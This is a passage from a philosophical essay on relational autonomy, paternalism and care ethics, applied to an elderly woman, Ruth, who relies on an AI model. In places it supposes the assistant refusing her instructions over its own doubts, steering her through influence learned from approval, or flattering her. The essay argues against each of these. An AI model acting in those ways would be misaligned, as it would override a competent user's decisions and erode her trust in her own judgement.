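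Taken literally, the second model also applies to the widow, since she would choose her husband if he were alive. Stoljar accepts that the test is a moral one, which excludes the widow because a natural death wrongs nobody. But a moral test is harder to apply to someone like Ruth. If the bus company drops an unprofitable route and Ruth stops wanting to go into town, we would have to decide whether old people who can't drive have a claim to transport before we could say whether her preference is autonomous. Oshana could skip that question and ask what Ruth can now do.

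### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Catriona Mackenzie thinks disputes like these persist because philosophers look for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's volume, she argues that autonomy has three dimensions, which affect one another but do not reduce to one underlying idea. Together the dimensions have seven conditions, and a person can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

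*Self-determination* means having the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out choices about what to value, who to be and what to do. Its freedom condition covers political and personal liberties, including freedom of conscience and freedom from coercion, manipulation and exploitation. Its opportunity condition requires real access to worthwhile options. Mackenzie takes the notion of an option partly from Joseph Raz, who sees options as whole pursuits, such as a profession or parenthood, that exist only where a culture sustains them. She also draws on the capabilities approach to justice, which looks at what people can do with their resources, such as whether someone with a free bus pass lives in a village that has buses.

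*Self-governance* means having the skills to make and act on decisions that fit one's practical identity, which is roughly a settled sense of who one is and what one cares about. The **competence** condition includes understanding information and self-control, but also reading emotions, imagining a different life and working things out in conversation. Mackenzie adopts Christman's test for **authenticity**, which is whether people would feel alienated from their motives if they reflected on them.

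*Self-authorisation* means seeing oneself as having the authority to run one's own life. **Accountability** requires a person to see herself as answerable to others and entitled to hold them answerable. The condition on **attitudes to oneself** requires appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, which a person can have despite ordinary doubts. **Social recognition** requires other people to treat her as someone who runs her own life. Mackenzie includes it because these attitudes to oneself rarely last long without it, except in a few heroic individuals.

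On this scheme, Christman and Oshana can both be right about the oppressed woman with firm commitments, because she governs herself but has little self-determination. A rich man with every option open to him may have plenty of self-determination but govern himself poorly. The scheme also lets the standard vary with the purpose. Mackenzie suggests that for democratic citizenship we might insist on extensive liberties and opportunities but require very little self-governance. For a medical decision, the patient's competence, authenticity and accountability matter most.

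The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether any of the dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, and Mackenzie in effect answers that it depends on the context. This flexibility has a drawback when we apply the theory to particular decisions. Penczek (2024) argues in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie* that the theory then needs at least one more condition, that the decision coheres with the person's practical identity. For example, if Ruth has prided herself all her life on checking every invoice, her request about her bills, "pay them without asking me", fits badly with who she is, even if she meets all seven conditions.

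### Sources of vulnerability

In a 2014 collection, Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds classify vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Everyone has it, though age and illness can increase it. *Situational* vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, such as poverty, bereavement or a remote address. *Pathogenic* vulnerability is created or made worse by a bad relationship or institution, sometimes one that was meant to help. For example, a disabled man needs a carer because of his body. If the agency that sends the carer ignores his complaints about her, it adds a new vulnerability to the one he already had.

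Mackenzie argues that vulnerability gives others a duty to respond, and that the response should aim to restore or foster the person's autonomy wherever possible. Paying Ruth's electricity bill when she forgets it protects her from harm, but the duty also favours arrangements that let her keep paying it herself. The qualification "wherever possible" allows for permanent losses of autonomy. Mackenzie also holds that weak autonomy is a reason to support people and reform the conditions that weakened it, not a justification for paternalism.

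### Ruth at two addresses

Ruth's case can show how the seven conditions work. At her first address, neighbours drop in and a bus runs into town. At the second, she has neither. She makes the same three requests in both places, for the same reasons. The scores below run from 0 to 3, where 3 means no serious shortfall. Both the scores and the scale are invented for this example and do not come from Mackenzie. The last column is a guess at the effects of a year at the second address.

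| Dimension | Condition | Neighbours and a bus | Neither, first day | Neither, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Opportunity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-governance | Competence | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Authenticity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-authorisation | Accountability | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | Attitudes to herself | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Social recognition | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nothing changes in Ruth's mind between the first two columns, so a causal theorist would say that she is exactly as autonomous as before, though at greater risk. On Mackenzie's account, she has already lost some autonomy because she can no longer get to the bank, a club or a friend's kitchen. The recognition score is more doubtful, because Anna and the doctor still treat Ruth as the person in charge, and having fewer people around is not the same as being looked down on. The score drops by a point because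 nobody nearby now asks for her opinion or trusts her with a spare key.

The changes in the last column are causal predictions, which could turn out wrong. Skills tend to fade without use, and people who seldom have to explain themselves may get worse at it. But plenty of solitary people read, write letters and stay sharp. Baumann criticises both Oshana and Christman for treating autonomy over a lifetime as a sum of autonomy at separate moments, and the table has a similar weakness. At a given level of confidence, Ruth would get the same score whether she was recovering her confidence or losing it. Adding up the columns would not help either, since nobody knows how many points of opportunity make up for a point of self-trust.

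Her requests also have different consequences at the two addresses. Telling Anna to stop coming would lose Ruth one visitor among several where she has neighbours, but perhaps her last visitor where she has none. Oshana's questions about insecurity reveal a similar difference in the request about bills, which puts Ruth's money and possibly her home at risk. At the first address, she could take the bus to the bank to challenge a strange payment, but at the second she would have to ask the assistant to check its own work or ring the daughter she has just told to stay away. Granting either request makes the other harder to undo, though each looks manageable by itself.

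A defender of user sovereignty can accept all of this and still insist that the decisions are Ruth's. The scores are consistent with that view, because living far from a bus stop doesn't reduce anyone's right to refuse visitors. But they count against the idea that respecting her autonomy only means carrying out her choices. At the second address, an assistant could follow every instruction perfectly without raising her score for opportunity above 1.

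### What an assistant can change

An assistant can do something about nearly all seven conditions, and it can do the most about opportunity. It can't bring back the bus, but it can find a volunteer driver, order a large-print library book or arrange a video call with an old colleague. It can either support or weaken Ruth's competence. Reading a letter aloud and explaining the choices in it makes up for some of her memory loss, while answering the letter for her saves her trouble but also deprives her of practice.

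The assistant's effect on Ruth's freedom depends largely on whether it refrains from steering her. Nobody is coercing her, but Mackenzie also lists freedom from manipulation, and a system that learned from users' approval may have learned to steer them without anyone intending it. This influence could also affect Ruth's authenticity by changing what she wants. As for accountability, the assistant can ask for her reasons, though it is easier to satisfy than Anna is.

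According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod holds that self-trust supports autonomy only when it is justified, and that the self-trust of people who overestimate their competence is not. An assistant that praises everything could therefore make Ruth feel more confident without making her more autonomous. Reminding her that she spotted the gas company's mistake in March would give her a reason to trust herself.

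Recognition is the condition an assistant is least able to supply. Kauppinen traces the idea to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who thought recognition has to be mutual and come from another free and rational being. Whether or not a machine could ever qualify, Ruth's standing with her bank, her doctor and her family depends on how they treat her, and three hours a day of deference from an assistant doesn't change that treatment. The assistant could help indirectly, for instance by drafting a letter that asks the surgery to speak to Ruth and not to Anna.

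Good service can also make Ruth more vulnerable without anyone intending it. Her failing memory is an inherent vulnerability, and the missing bus is a situational one. The assistant eases both by ordering the shopping, paying the bills and writing the letters. Because everything runs smoothly, Anna stops asking about the post. The pharmacist, who used to notice when Ruth seemed confused, no longer sees her. After a year, neither Ruth nor anyone else knows which accounts she has. If the provider then changes the product or the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice, Ruth is less able to cope than she was before the assistant started helping.

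Ruth's vulnerability is pathogenic because the assistant's help displaced the people and habits that would have let her notice a mistake and do something about it. If the pharmacist still saw her every week and Anna still knew where the bank statements were, the same fraudulent invoice would be a nuisance they could sort out together. Relying on a service does not by itself make a vulnerability pathogenic. Ruth relies on her plumber too, and without the assistant she might have spent the winter with the electricity cut off.

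## Whether relational autonomy licenses paternalism

On Oshana's and Mackenzie's theories, Ruth is less autonomous at the address without neighbours or a bus. If a provider accepted one of these theories, along with the common view that autonomy is what entitles people to make their own decisions, it would have a reason to give Ruth's instructions less weight because she is isolated. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks it is a serious defect of socially constitutive accounts that they support inferences like this, and defenders of these accounts disagree about how to block them.

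### Khader's argument

Khader proposes to judge a conception of autonomy by what follows when people apply it in an unjust world. She does not start from intuitions about who is autonomous, because feminists' intuitions conflict. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana treats such a person as an example of its loss.

1. One of the main jobs of the concept of autonomy is to limit paternalism. We defer to people's decisions about their own lives because those decisions are autonomous.
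2. On a socially constitutive account, living in acceptable social conditions is part of being autonomous.
3. Oppressed people, by definition, lack some of those conditions.
4. So oppressed people are less autonomous than the people who dominate them, whatever they are like as individuals.
5. So they have a weaker claim to be free of interference, although they are the people who most need that protection.

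Khader accepts some interference, and she agrees with feminists who say that a fixation on non-interference has often protected men at women's expense. But she objects to hard paternalism, mostly because it can harm the people it is meant to help. Restrictions on beauty practices, for example, might ease the pressure on women in general but deprive disabled women of a way to resist being seen as sexless.

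Outsiders also misread people's reasons. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because girls who finish school find no decent jobs, and marriage offers some security. Policymakers who think she lacks autonomy have little reason to ask why she is leaving school. They may try to raise her aspirations when the problem is violence in the classroom, or leave girls like her worse off by cutting them off from small loans.

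Oshana objects to the whole argument on the grounds that oppressed people's autonomy is reduced by their circumstances, not by a concept. Khader replies that when several conceptions are reasonable, we have some choice between them and should consider how people will use the one we choose. This won't persuade anyone who thinks philosophers should discover what autonomy is, even if the answer is inconvenient. But the misuse Khader fears does happen. She quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories conclude that women's "bad" choices need no respect.

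### Lydia's bargain

Khader's main example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, keeps to a certain body shape and wears expensive clothes because colleagues then see her as more competent. She also asserts herself selectively and indirectly so that they won't think her aggressive. This may bring her better cases and promotions, but it also takes time and money that her male colleagues don't have to spend, and it may reinforce the expectations that burden her. Khader calls such a set of options tragic because Lydia can either comply and do well or resist and harm her own interests.

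Khader describes three routes by which a constitutive account could lead to excessive paternalism towards someone like Lydia.

Lydia's white male colleagues live in conditions that meet the theory's standard and she doesn't, so they would be entitled to more authority over their lives than she would over hers. Other people would also have a respectable reason to be more suspicious of her account of her interests than of theirs.

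The usual objection to coercing people for their own good is that it violates their autonomy, but this objection weakens if they have little autonomy to violate. If having options is part of autonomy, coercion can even seem to increase it, since some options are easiest to secure by force. The philosopher Clare Chambers has argued for a ban on breast implants, which would free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. By the same reasoning, Lydia's firm could forbid her to straighten her hair.

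Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy looking and behaving as she does. A ban would then take away something she cares about, even if it gave women more options in the long run. If options and the ability to live by one's own values are treated as parts of a single good, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other, which hides what Lydia loses. Khader accepts that the ban might still be justified, but she wants the people who impose it to recognize that loss.

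If premise 1 is true, the charge of unequal standing follows almost directly from the definitions. The charge about coercion needs further support, because removing one objection to a ban does not supply a reason to impose one. The problem of hidden losses would remain even if premise 1 were false, since it arises from treating options and values as one good.

### Narayan's shrine and Christman's citizens

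Khader's view that compliance can be shrewd owes much to Uma Narayan. *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan 2002) criticises two "specters" in Western discussions of other women: the "prisoner of patriarchy", who is oppressed entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy", who fully accepts its norms. Narayan's counterexample is a community of women in Delhi who live in purdah, the practice of veiling and secluding women. They veil partly because their families depend on income from a Sufi shrine, which in turn depends on the women being seen as pure. Such a woman may dislike the veil and still have good reason to resist a campaign against it.

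The women who follow purdah meet Narayan's thin standard of autonomy, and so does Lydia. The standard explains little of what is wrong with purdah, but Narayan can criticise the practice as unjust without claiming that these women lack autonomy. The standard's weakness is that it excludes people with serious impairments, so someone with advanced dementia loses its protection just when others are most inclined to make decisions for them.

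Christman objects that theories like Oshana's are perfectionist, meaning that they treat some values as valid for a person whether or not she accepts them. If autonomy requires equality, a woman who sincerely embraces a religious hierarchy cannot be autonomous. Christman uses autonomy to decide whose consent counts in politics, so he worries about silencing such women as well as interfering with them.

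Stoljar (2017), in *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, replies that the charge conflates separate claims. A theorist can hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and still deny that the state should promote those things. Christman's own theory also relies on values that some people reject. It requires people to be able to reflect critically, which for many women depends on equal education for girls.

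Stoljar also argues that a state can promote contested ideals and still respect the citizens who disagree, because respect depends on how it reaches its decisions. A judge who rules against someone can respect them by hearing their evidence and answering their arguments. This may be right about courts and legislatures, but it doesn't apply to Ruth's case. A judge has authority to settle a dispute, whereas nobody else has authority to decide whether Ruth must receive visitors. If an assistant listened to her reasons and then refused to send her message, it would still be overruling her.

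Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, accepts that constitutive accounts are perfectionist, but only thinly. He argues that they count against the power relations that paternalism needs, and that if they imply that many of us lack autonomy, the fault lies with the world. A theory that condemns domination gives grounds for objecting to an official who dominates Lydia for her own good. But it may give weaker grounds for objecting to a single, well-supervised intervention that leaves her with more control than before. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

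### Mackenzie's two patients

Mackenzie (2019) offers a way to doubt that a choice is autonomous without overriding it. *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*, the Spanish translation of a 2008 article, compares two patients.

Ms B, a 43-year-old woman paralysed from the neck down, asked a British hospital to switch off her ventilator. Three psychiatrists judged her competent, but two then changed their assessments, and the hospital kept the ventilator on and prescribed antidepressants. In 2002 the High Court found her competent and ruled in her favour. Mackenzie thinks the real issue was a clash of values between Ms B and some of the staff.

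Mackenzie bases the example of Mrs H on a clinical case. Mrs H has lost part of a leg to bone cancer, and her husband has left her because he finds her disability a burden and is ashamed of her. She has always based her sense of worth on being a wife, and she now feels worthless. Her doctors think her short- and medium-term prospects are fairly good, but she tells them that she wants to die and will refuse further treatment if the cancer spreads.

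Mackenzie argues that Mrs H's *normative authority* over this decision is in doubt. This is the standing to decide important matters in one's life for one's own reasons. It depends on the self-respect and recognition that Mackenzie's later scheme places under self-authorisation, and Mrs H's husband has left her with little of either. Mackenzie therefore thinks that her doctors should try to understand how she sees her situation and then try to change that view, ideally with help from her family. Mrs H might come to value her life as a grandmother or a friend, or return to sewing, at which she is gifted. Mackenzie thinks that doctors can do this without coercing her if they do it sensitively.

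Mackenzie separates the question of which capacities autonomy requires from the question of how to treat people who lack some of them. In her view, anyone who meets a low threshold for citizenship is entitled to freedom from state paternalism. She uses the richer standard of autonomy to explain what is wrong with abusive marriages and unjust institutions. She also points out that Christman faces the same problem, since his procedural theory probably implies that Mrs H's choice is non-autonomous too. Khader concedes in a footnote that oppression can stunt the skills that procedural theories require, but she argues that these theories leave open whether it has done so in a given case. On a constitutive account, Lydia would fall short of autonomy however well she reflected.

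Khader thinks this separation is ad hoc unless its defenders can say what protects people from coercion if autonomy doesn't. Mackenzie has suggested rationality, Stoljar harm and Oshana negative freedom (the absence of interference), but Khader replies that liberals usually care about such things because they care about autonomy. A recent proposal by Jonathan Parry looks more independent of autonomy. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), Parry holds that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. Nobody thinks a poor man has a weaker right not to be hit because he has fewer options. If Parry is right, having fewer options doesn't weaken Lydia's right against interference for her own good either.

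With a foundation of this kind, the separation answers the charges of unequal standing and coercion. It also means conceding Khader's central point, because the constitutive idea of autonomy no longer limits paternalism. This does little damage to Mackenzie's position, since she can still use the richer idea to explain what Mrs H has lost. Some of the remaining disagreement is about who gets to use the word "autonomy", but this matters in practice because a busy doctor who reads "not autonomous" in a patient's notes may not ask separately whether interference is justified.

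The separation does not solve the problem of hidden losses. Mackenzie at least records Lydia's loss of self-governance separately from her gain in options, but Khader asks how we should weigh one against the other. A relational theorist could answer that only Lydia may decide whether the new options make up for what she would lose. That seems right, but it makes self-governance decisive, and Khader would take this as a sign that self-governance was the core of autonomy all along.

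Mrs H's case also shows the limits of persuasion. Her doctors have time to talk to her because her refusal takes effect only if the cancer spreads. If it does spread and she still refuses treatment, what they should do is not clear from Mackenzie's account. Mackenzie thinks that simply accepting the refusal now, for the reasons Mrs H gives, would not respect Mrs H's autonomy, but forcing treatment on her later would be the coercion that Mackenzie says her approach avoids.

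### How doubt can confirm itself

*Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism* (Christman, 2014) raises a complication for both sides. Christman imagines Irina, who has just escaped forced prostitution in a foreign country and may go back to the brothel. On the standard approach, an aid worker first assesses whether Irina is autonomous and then decides whether to intervene. Christman objects that the worker's own behaviour helps determine the result. If the worker is dismissive or condescending, Irina may lose the confidence to weigh her options, be judged not to be autonomous and so lose her protection from interference.

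Keeping a polite distance could have the same effect. Christman distinguishes *respecting* autonomy, which limits what we may do to a person, from *valuing* it, which gives us reason to help bring it about. A worker who only respected Irina's autonomy could leave her alone, but one who valued it would talk through her options with her and treat her as someone whose judgement counts.

Christman had warned against the paternalism of relational theories, but here he comes close to Mackenzie. His position avoids Khader's objection only if respect still limits what people may do in the name of valuing autonomy. Otherwise, his position would allow the worker to lock Irina in a hostel to help her become autonomous. He also admits that the example is simplified, since many women in her position have highly developed ways of surviving and defending themselves.

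### Supported decision-making

Khader's problem also arises in law. Under traditional guardianship, a court that finds a person incapable of managing her affairs gives someone else the power to decide for her, so she can lose the right to decide because she needs help. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, instead gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing both to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises. The article also requires states to provide any support disabled people may need to exercise this capacity.

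This is the basis for supported decision-making, which means helping a person form, express and carry out a decision that remains theirs. For example, a friend might explain a tenancy agreement in plain words to a man with a learning disability, remind him that he wanted to live near his brother, and go with him to meet the landlord. The man then decides whether to sign. Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, because a supporter can easily end up steering the decision.

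Lawyers and governments disagree about whether anyone may ever decide in the person's place. In its first General Comment, in 2014, the committee that monitors the Convention said that states must replace substitute decision-making altogether and that poor decision-making skills never justify removing someone's legal capacity. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it said, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests. Canada and Australia had already declared that they read Article 12 as permitting substitute decision-making in some circumstances, in Australia's case only as a last resort.

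Critics of the committee, many of them psychiatrists, say that a delirious patient may die before support has any effect, and that interpreting the will of an unconscious man amounts to deciding for him. The committee can answer that the standard used to make the decision still matters. If the man is a Jehovah's Witness who has always refused blood, a transfusion might be in his best interests but against his will. But suppose a man who has managed his diabetes carefully for thirty years becomes confused and pushes his insulin away. His settled will and his present preference conflict, and somebody else has to choose which to follow. An absolute ban on substitute decision-making is hard to defend in such a case, although guardianship has been used far more widely than that.

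The evidence on how well support works is thin. Some of the best comes from joint crisis plans, in which people with severe mental illness and their clinicians agree in advance on treatment in a crisis. In a trial of 160 patients published by Claire Henderson and colleagues in 2004, 13% of those with a plan later underwent compulsory admission or treatment, against 27% of those without. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues tested the plans again with 569 patients in 2013 and found no reliable difference in compulsory admissions (18% against 20%). Simone Farrelly and colleagues investigated what had hindered the plans and found that some clinicians believed they already shared decisions with patients, or worried that patients would choose unsuitable treatments.

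These trials tested only one kind of advance planning in psychiatry. Studies of people with dementia or learning disabilities are mostly small and seldom include a comparison group. The case for supported decision-making therefore still rests more on people's right to decide than on evidence that they fare better with support. Supported decision-making has one clear advantage over Narayan's thin standard as an answer to Khader, because people don't have to pass a competence test before their decisions count.

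### Who sets the terms

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, approach the problem by reviewing research on assistive technology, such as speech devices and robots that help people eat. They searched the main human–computer interaction venues from 2011 to mid-2025, found 605 papers on the social side of accessibility, and selected 90 for close reading. Jang extracted 362 concepts from these papers and grouped them into 46 codes and then six themes. They interpreted the results using theories of motivation, social interaction and disability.

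Many of the 90 papers equated autonomy with doing things unaided. One described a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous by reducing their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred help. In another, people who stutter designed tools for online meetings, including a signal for "I'm not done". They wanted to keep talking with others, but with more control over the pace.

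Jang and colleagues conclude that the important question is who sets the terms on which a person lives. They define *relational sovereignty* as the recognised power to choose between independence and interdependence and to decide the conditions of either. On this view, dependence means living on terms that others impose, whether or not one has a helper. Disabled activists have long criticised care on similar grounds. The Relational Sovereignty Matrix combines the distinction between independence and interdependence with the question of who sets the terms. This version uses invented examples about Ruth's bills.

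| | Others set the terms | Ruth sets the terms, and others uphold them |
|---|---|---|
| Without direct human help | Her bank closes its branch and leaves her with an app she can't follow | She pays her bills from a large-print list that she asked for |
| With human help | Anna takes over the chequebook "to be safe" | Anna checks the bills each month because Ruth asked her to, and stops if Ruth says so |

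In both cells on the left, someone else has decided how Ruth will manage, though she gets more help in one than in the other. An assistant that paid everything would belong in the top row, since no human would be helping her directly. It would belong on the right if she could see what it was doing, change it and stop it, and otherwise on the left.

The study is better evidence that this distinction is useful than of how often people live on imposed terms. The first author did the screening, selection and initial coding, and deliberately chose papers that discussed independence and interdependence at length. The matrix still avoids Khader's objection. Sovereignty in this sense requires recognition from others, so isolated and oppressed people will often have little of it. But a low score means that somebody else is already setting their terms, which is hardly a reason to impose more terms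 on them.

### When the assistant doubts Ruth

If the assistant suspects that Ruth wants Anna to stop coming because Ruth thinks she is a burden, Mackenzie and Christman give it good reason to raise this with her. But if Ruth has heard the concern and still wants the message sent, the assistant's doubt does not give it authority to refuse.

The assistant's grounds for doubt also matter. If Ruth mentioned a quarrel with Anna an hour ago, the assistant has a reason to check, and it would have just as good a reason with a 35-year-old. If it questions her more closely just because she is old and lives alone, it gives her the unequal standing that Khader objects to.

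Frequent questioning can also do harm. Ruth knows that her memory is getting worse, and if an assistant asks several times a day whether she is sure, she may conclude that she can't trust herself. She might then hesitate more, which the assistant could take as further evidence that she is confused. Ruth has also asked it to stop suggesting phone calls. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that people's authority over their choices depends partly on others recognising it. If the assistant treats her request only as a sign of low mood, it fails to recognise that she has made a decision.

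Supported decision-making is a better model for the bills than silent obedience or refusal. The assistant can explain what Ruth would be giving up and ask how she wants to monitor the payments. She might choose a monthly list, a limit above which it must ask her, or a copy of the statements for a friend. If she understands the risk and wants none of these, the arguments so far support paying her ordinary bills as she asks. A provider could still require confirmation for very large payments, but it should apply this rule to all customers and justify it by the risk of fraud or error, not by an estimate of how autonomous Ruth is.

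In Ms B's case, the doctors' doubts about her competence were hard to separate from their dislike of her decision. This suggests the assistant should also check whether it would question Ruth's competence if she had made a different decision. It probably wouldn't have if she had asked it to invite Anna twice a week.

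## Dependency and care: Kittay, Held and Tronto

The argument so far has been about whether Ruth's choices are her own and what others may do if they aren't. The ethics of care starts instead from what a person needs and who will meet those needs. A newborn has chosen nothing and a man under anaesthetic can't choose, yet other people owe them both a great deal. Care ethicists think philosophers have treated such people as exceptions for too long, since everyone starts life helpless and many of us will need help washing at the end of it.

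The approach took shape in the early 1980s. The philosopher Sara Ruddick published an essay in 1980 on the thinking that bringing up children requires, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan followed in 1982 with *In a Different Voice*. Gilligan had worked with Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development put reasoning from universal principles at the top and seemed to show girls progressing more slowly than boys. She noticed that Kohlberg had built the scale by studying only boys. When she interviewed women, many of them approached a moral problem by asking who would be hurt and what would happen to the relationships involved. Some researchers doubt that women and men with similar education and jobs differ much in this. Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, argues that Gilligan matters to moral theory for suggesting that people can interpret the same problem from a perspective of justice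 or one of care, rather than for her findings about women.

### Carers who need care

Eva Feder Kittay came to the subject partly through her daughter Sesha, who has severe intellectual disabilities. Kittay wrote in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011) that Sesha, at 40, could not speak, read or do anything without help, but loved music, bathing, good food and company.

Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) begins with *inevitable dependency*, which comes with infancy, serious illness, some disabilities and frail old age. No reform would abolish it, and Kittay regards it as neither good nor bad. She contrasts it with dependency that social arrangements create, for example when a wife has no income because she does all the housework, or a disabled man lives on benefits because nobody will adapt a workplace for him.

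Kittay calls looking after people who can't manage alone *dependency work*. The worker has to put her own wants aside long enough to see what the other person needs. This makes it harder for her to look after herself, so she comes to depend on others in turn, which Kittay calls *secondary dependency*. The mother of a newborn, for example, needs somebody else to bring in money and food. That gives the provider power over her, and she can't easily leave because the baby would suffer.

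A baby can't repay the person who cares for it, so the usual idea of fairness as an exchange between two people doesn't help. Kittay's alternative is *doulia*, a word she adapted from "doula", a woman who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her child. The principle is that people who care for those who can't fend for themselves are entitled to support from others, including society at large. Everyone has reason to accept it, since everyone survived infancy because someone cared for them.

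Suppose that when Anna visits on Sundays, she also fills Ruth's pill box, changes the bed and throws out spoiled food. She has given up a day's paid work each week to take Ruth to appointments, and now relies on her husband's wages. Ruth can thank her but can't restore her income. Under doulia, Anna's claim for support is mostly against others, such as a brother who never visits, her employer and the state.

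### Practice, value and relational persons

Held describes care as both a practice and a value. The practice is work that people can do well or badly and can get better at, and the value supplies standards for judging that work. An aide in a nursing home who washes the residents quickly and roughly is taking part in the practice but falling short of the value. Held needs both because most care goes on in unequal households and badly paid jobs, so we can't work out what carers ought to do just by describing what they do.

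Held also thinks people are relational, meaning that their relationships partly make them who they are. Even someone who seems independent relies on a network of others who make that independence possible. For Held, autonomy is the ability to reshape relationships and form new ones, which can include moving away from some people. Her theory therefore gives Ruth no general duty to go on receiving Anna.

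Held thinks that people in a caring relationship often act for themselves and the other person together, so sorting their motives into selfish and altruistic ones is misleading. This changes how we might understand Ruth's reasons for ending her daughter Anna's visits. Ruth may have noticed that they bicker every Sunday over the state of the fridge, and that they got on better when they only spoke by phone. If so, she would be ending the visits for the sake of the relationship, and an assistant that recorded this as "user prefers less contact with daughter" would have misunderstood her.

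### Tronto's phases

In 1990 Berenice Fisher and the political theorist Joan Tronto defined caring broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible, which includes work such as hospital laundry. Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides caring into four phases, each with its own virtue. In 2013 she added a fifth phase, which requires a society to meet needs in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom for all. The examples in the last column are invented.

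| Phase | Virtue | Ruth's electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Anna finds a final demand behind the clock |
| Taking care of: accepting that one must act | Responsibility | Anna undertakes to get it sorted out |
| Care-giving: doing the work | Competence | She checks the meter, disputes the reading and helps Ruth pay |
| Care-receiving: seeing how the person responds | Responsiveness | Ruth says she is relieved, but hated having her shelves searched |
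| Caring with: sharing care fairly | Solidarity, trust and respect | Anna's brother takes over every other month |

User sovereignty assumes that the user completes the first two phases. If Ruth tells her assistant to pay a bill, she has already noticed the need and taken responsibility for it, and the assistant only has to be competent. This works well for most adults. But memory loss affects noticing, and Ruth can't ask for help with a bill she has forgotten. It is sensible for her to ask the assistant to pay everything without checking with her, but this also removes the fourth phase, because nobody will find out how the arrangement suits her.

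In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) applies the phases to machines and concludes that AI should serve as a "care prosthesis" that extends a human carer's attention or skill without replacing the relationship. Parks also suggests that companion robots often fail at the fourth phase, because people have no way to signal their loneliness to the robots once the novelty fades. This worry is plausible, though Parks supports it with philosophical argument rather than statistics.

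The Norwegian sociologist Kari Waerness distinguishes care, which people could not provide for themselves, from personal service, which they could provide but leave to somebody else. A husband who expects his wife to clean up after him is receiving service. Power usually lies with the recipient in service and with the helper in care. Comparing an assistant to a secretary treats its work as service, which is roughly accurate if Ruth can pay her bills but finds them dull. As her memory gets worse, the same payments gradually become care, and power passes to whoever controls them, even though the assistant is doing what it did before.

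### When help counts as care

In *Learning from My Daughter* (2019), Kittay argues that care is complete only when the other person takes it up as care. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) explains that Kittay bases this claim on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between words for tasks and words for achievements. Someone can hunt for their keys without finding them, and a doctor can treat a patient without curing him. Kittay thinks "care", in its full moral sense, is an achievement word like "find" and "cure", so someone who unknowingly waters a plant with vinegar means well but hasn't cared for it.

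Care for a person succeeds when it furthers their flourishing in a way they accept. Kittay told Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another’s actions as care*, that she prefers "taking up" to "receiving" because receiving sounds passive. She allows that an unconscious patient's body can take up care. In her favourite example, Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get Sesha through exercises a therapist had prescribed. Sesha ignored her. Peggy eventually followed Sesha's eyes and saw that she was watching a leaf fall.

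Kittay uses this condition to separate care from what she calls maternalism, in which the helper already knows what is good for the other person. If Anna ignores Ruth's message and lets herself in with a casserole, she can't justify the visit as care unless Ruth comes to accept it. But Ruth's approval isn't enough, because the help must also contribute to her flourishing. An assistant that agreed with everything she said would please her but might not help her flourish. Kittay adds that a carer should refuse demands that are immoral or unjust to the carer.

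Bennett thinks that requiring uptake for care is too strict. Doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing, so even "cure" doesn't depend on uptake. Caring is in any case more like treating than curing, since it has no set endpoint. Requiring uptake also leaves no room for mediocre care. Bennett prefers to say that care comes in degrees and that the recipient's response matters a great deal to how good it is.

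The cared-for person's response can also mislead. Nel Noddings, whose work Kittay builds on, admits that people sometimes act as though they feel cared for to spare the carer's feelings. Ruth may have spent two years praising Sunday lunches she dreaded. If so, her request to the assistant is the most honest response she has given to Anna's care, and Anna needs to hear it.

Another reason completion is a weak defence against paternalism is that it can come after the carer has acted. Kittay compares uptake to the gratitude that parents expect from their children later, and says that if it never comes, perhaps what they did wasn't care. A carer who is confident of being thanked can impose a great deal in the meantime, and a person with few other visitors may give thanks because she can't risk offending this one. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, likewise argues that Kittay's standard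 gives no effective protection against paternalistic abuse. He proposes an objective standard of good care that adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care.

An objective standard would identify a carer as harmful even when the victim has learned to be grateful. But without a strong requirement of respect, it would also encourage carers who are sure they know best. Neither proposal removes the need for a separate right to refuse, such as Parry defends. Uptake is more useful as evidence of how well care is going, and as a reason for Anna to stop describing unwanted visits as something she does for Ruth.

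### What a refusal cancels

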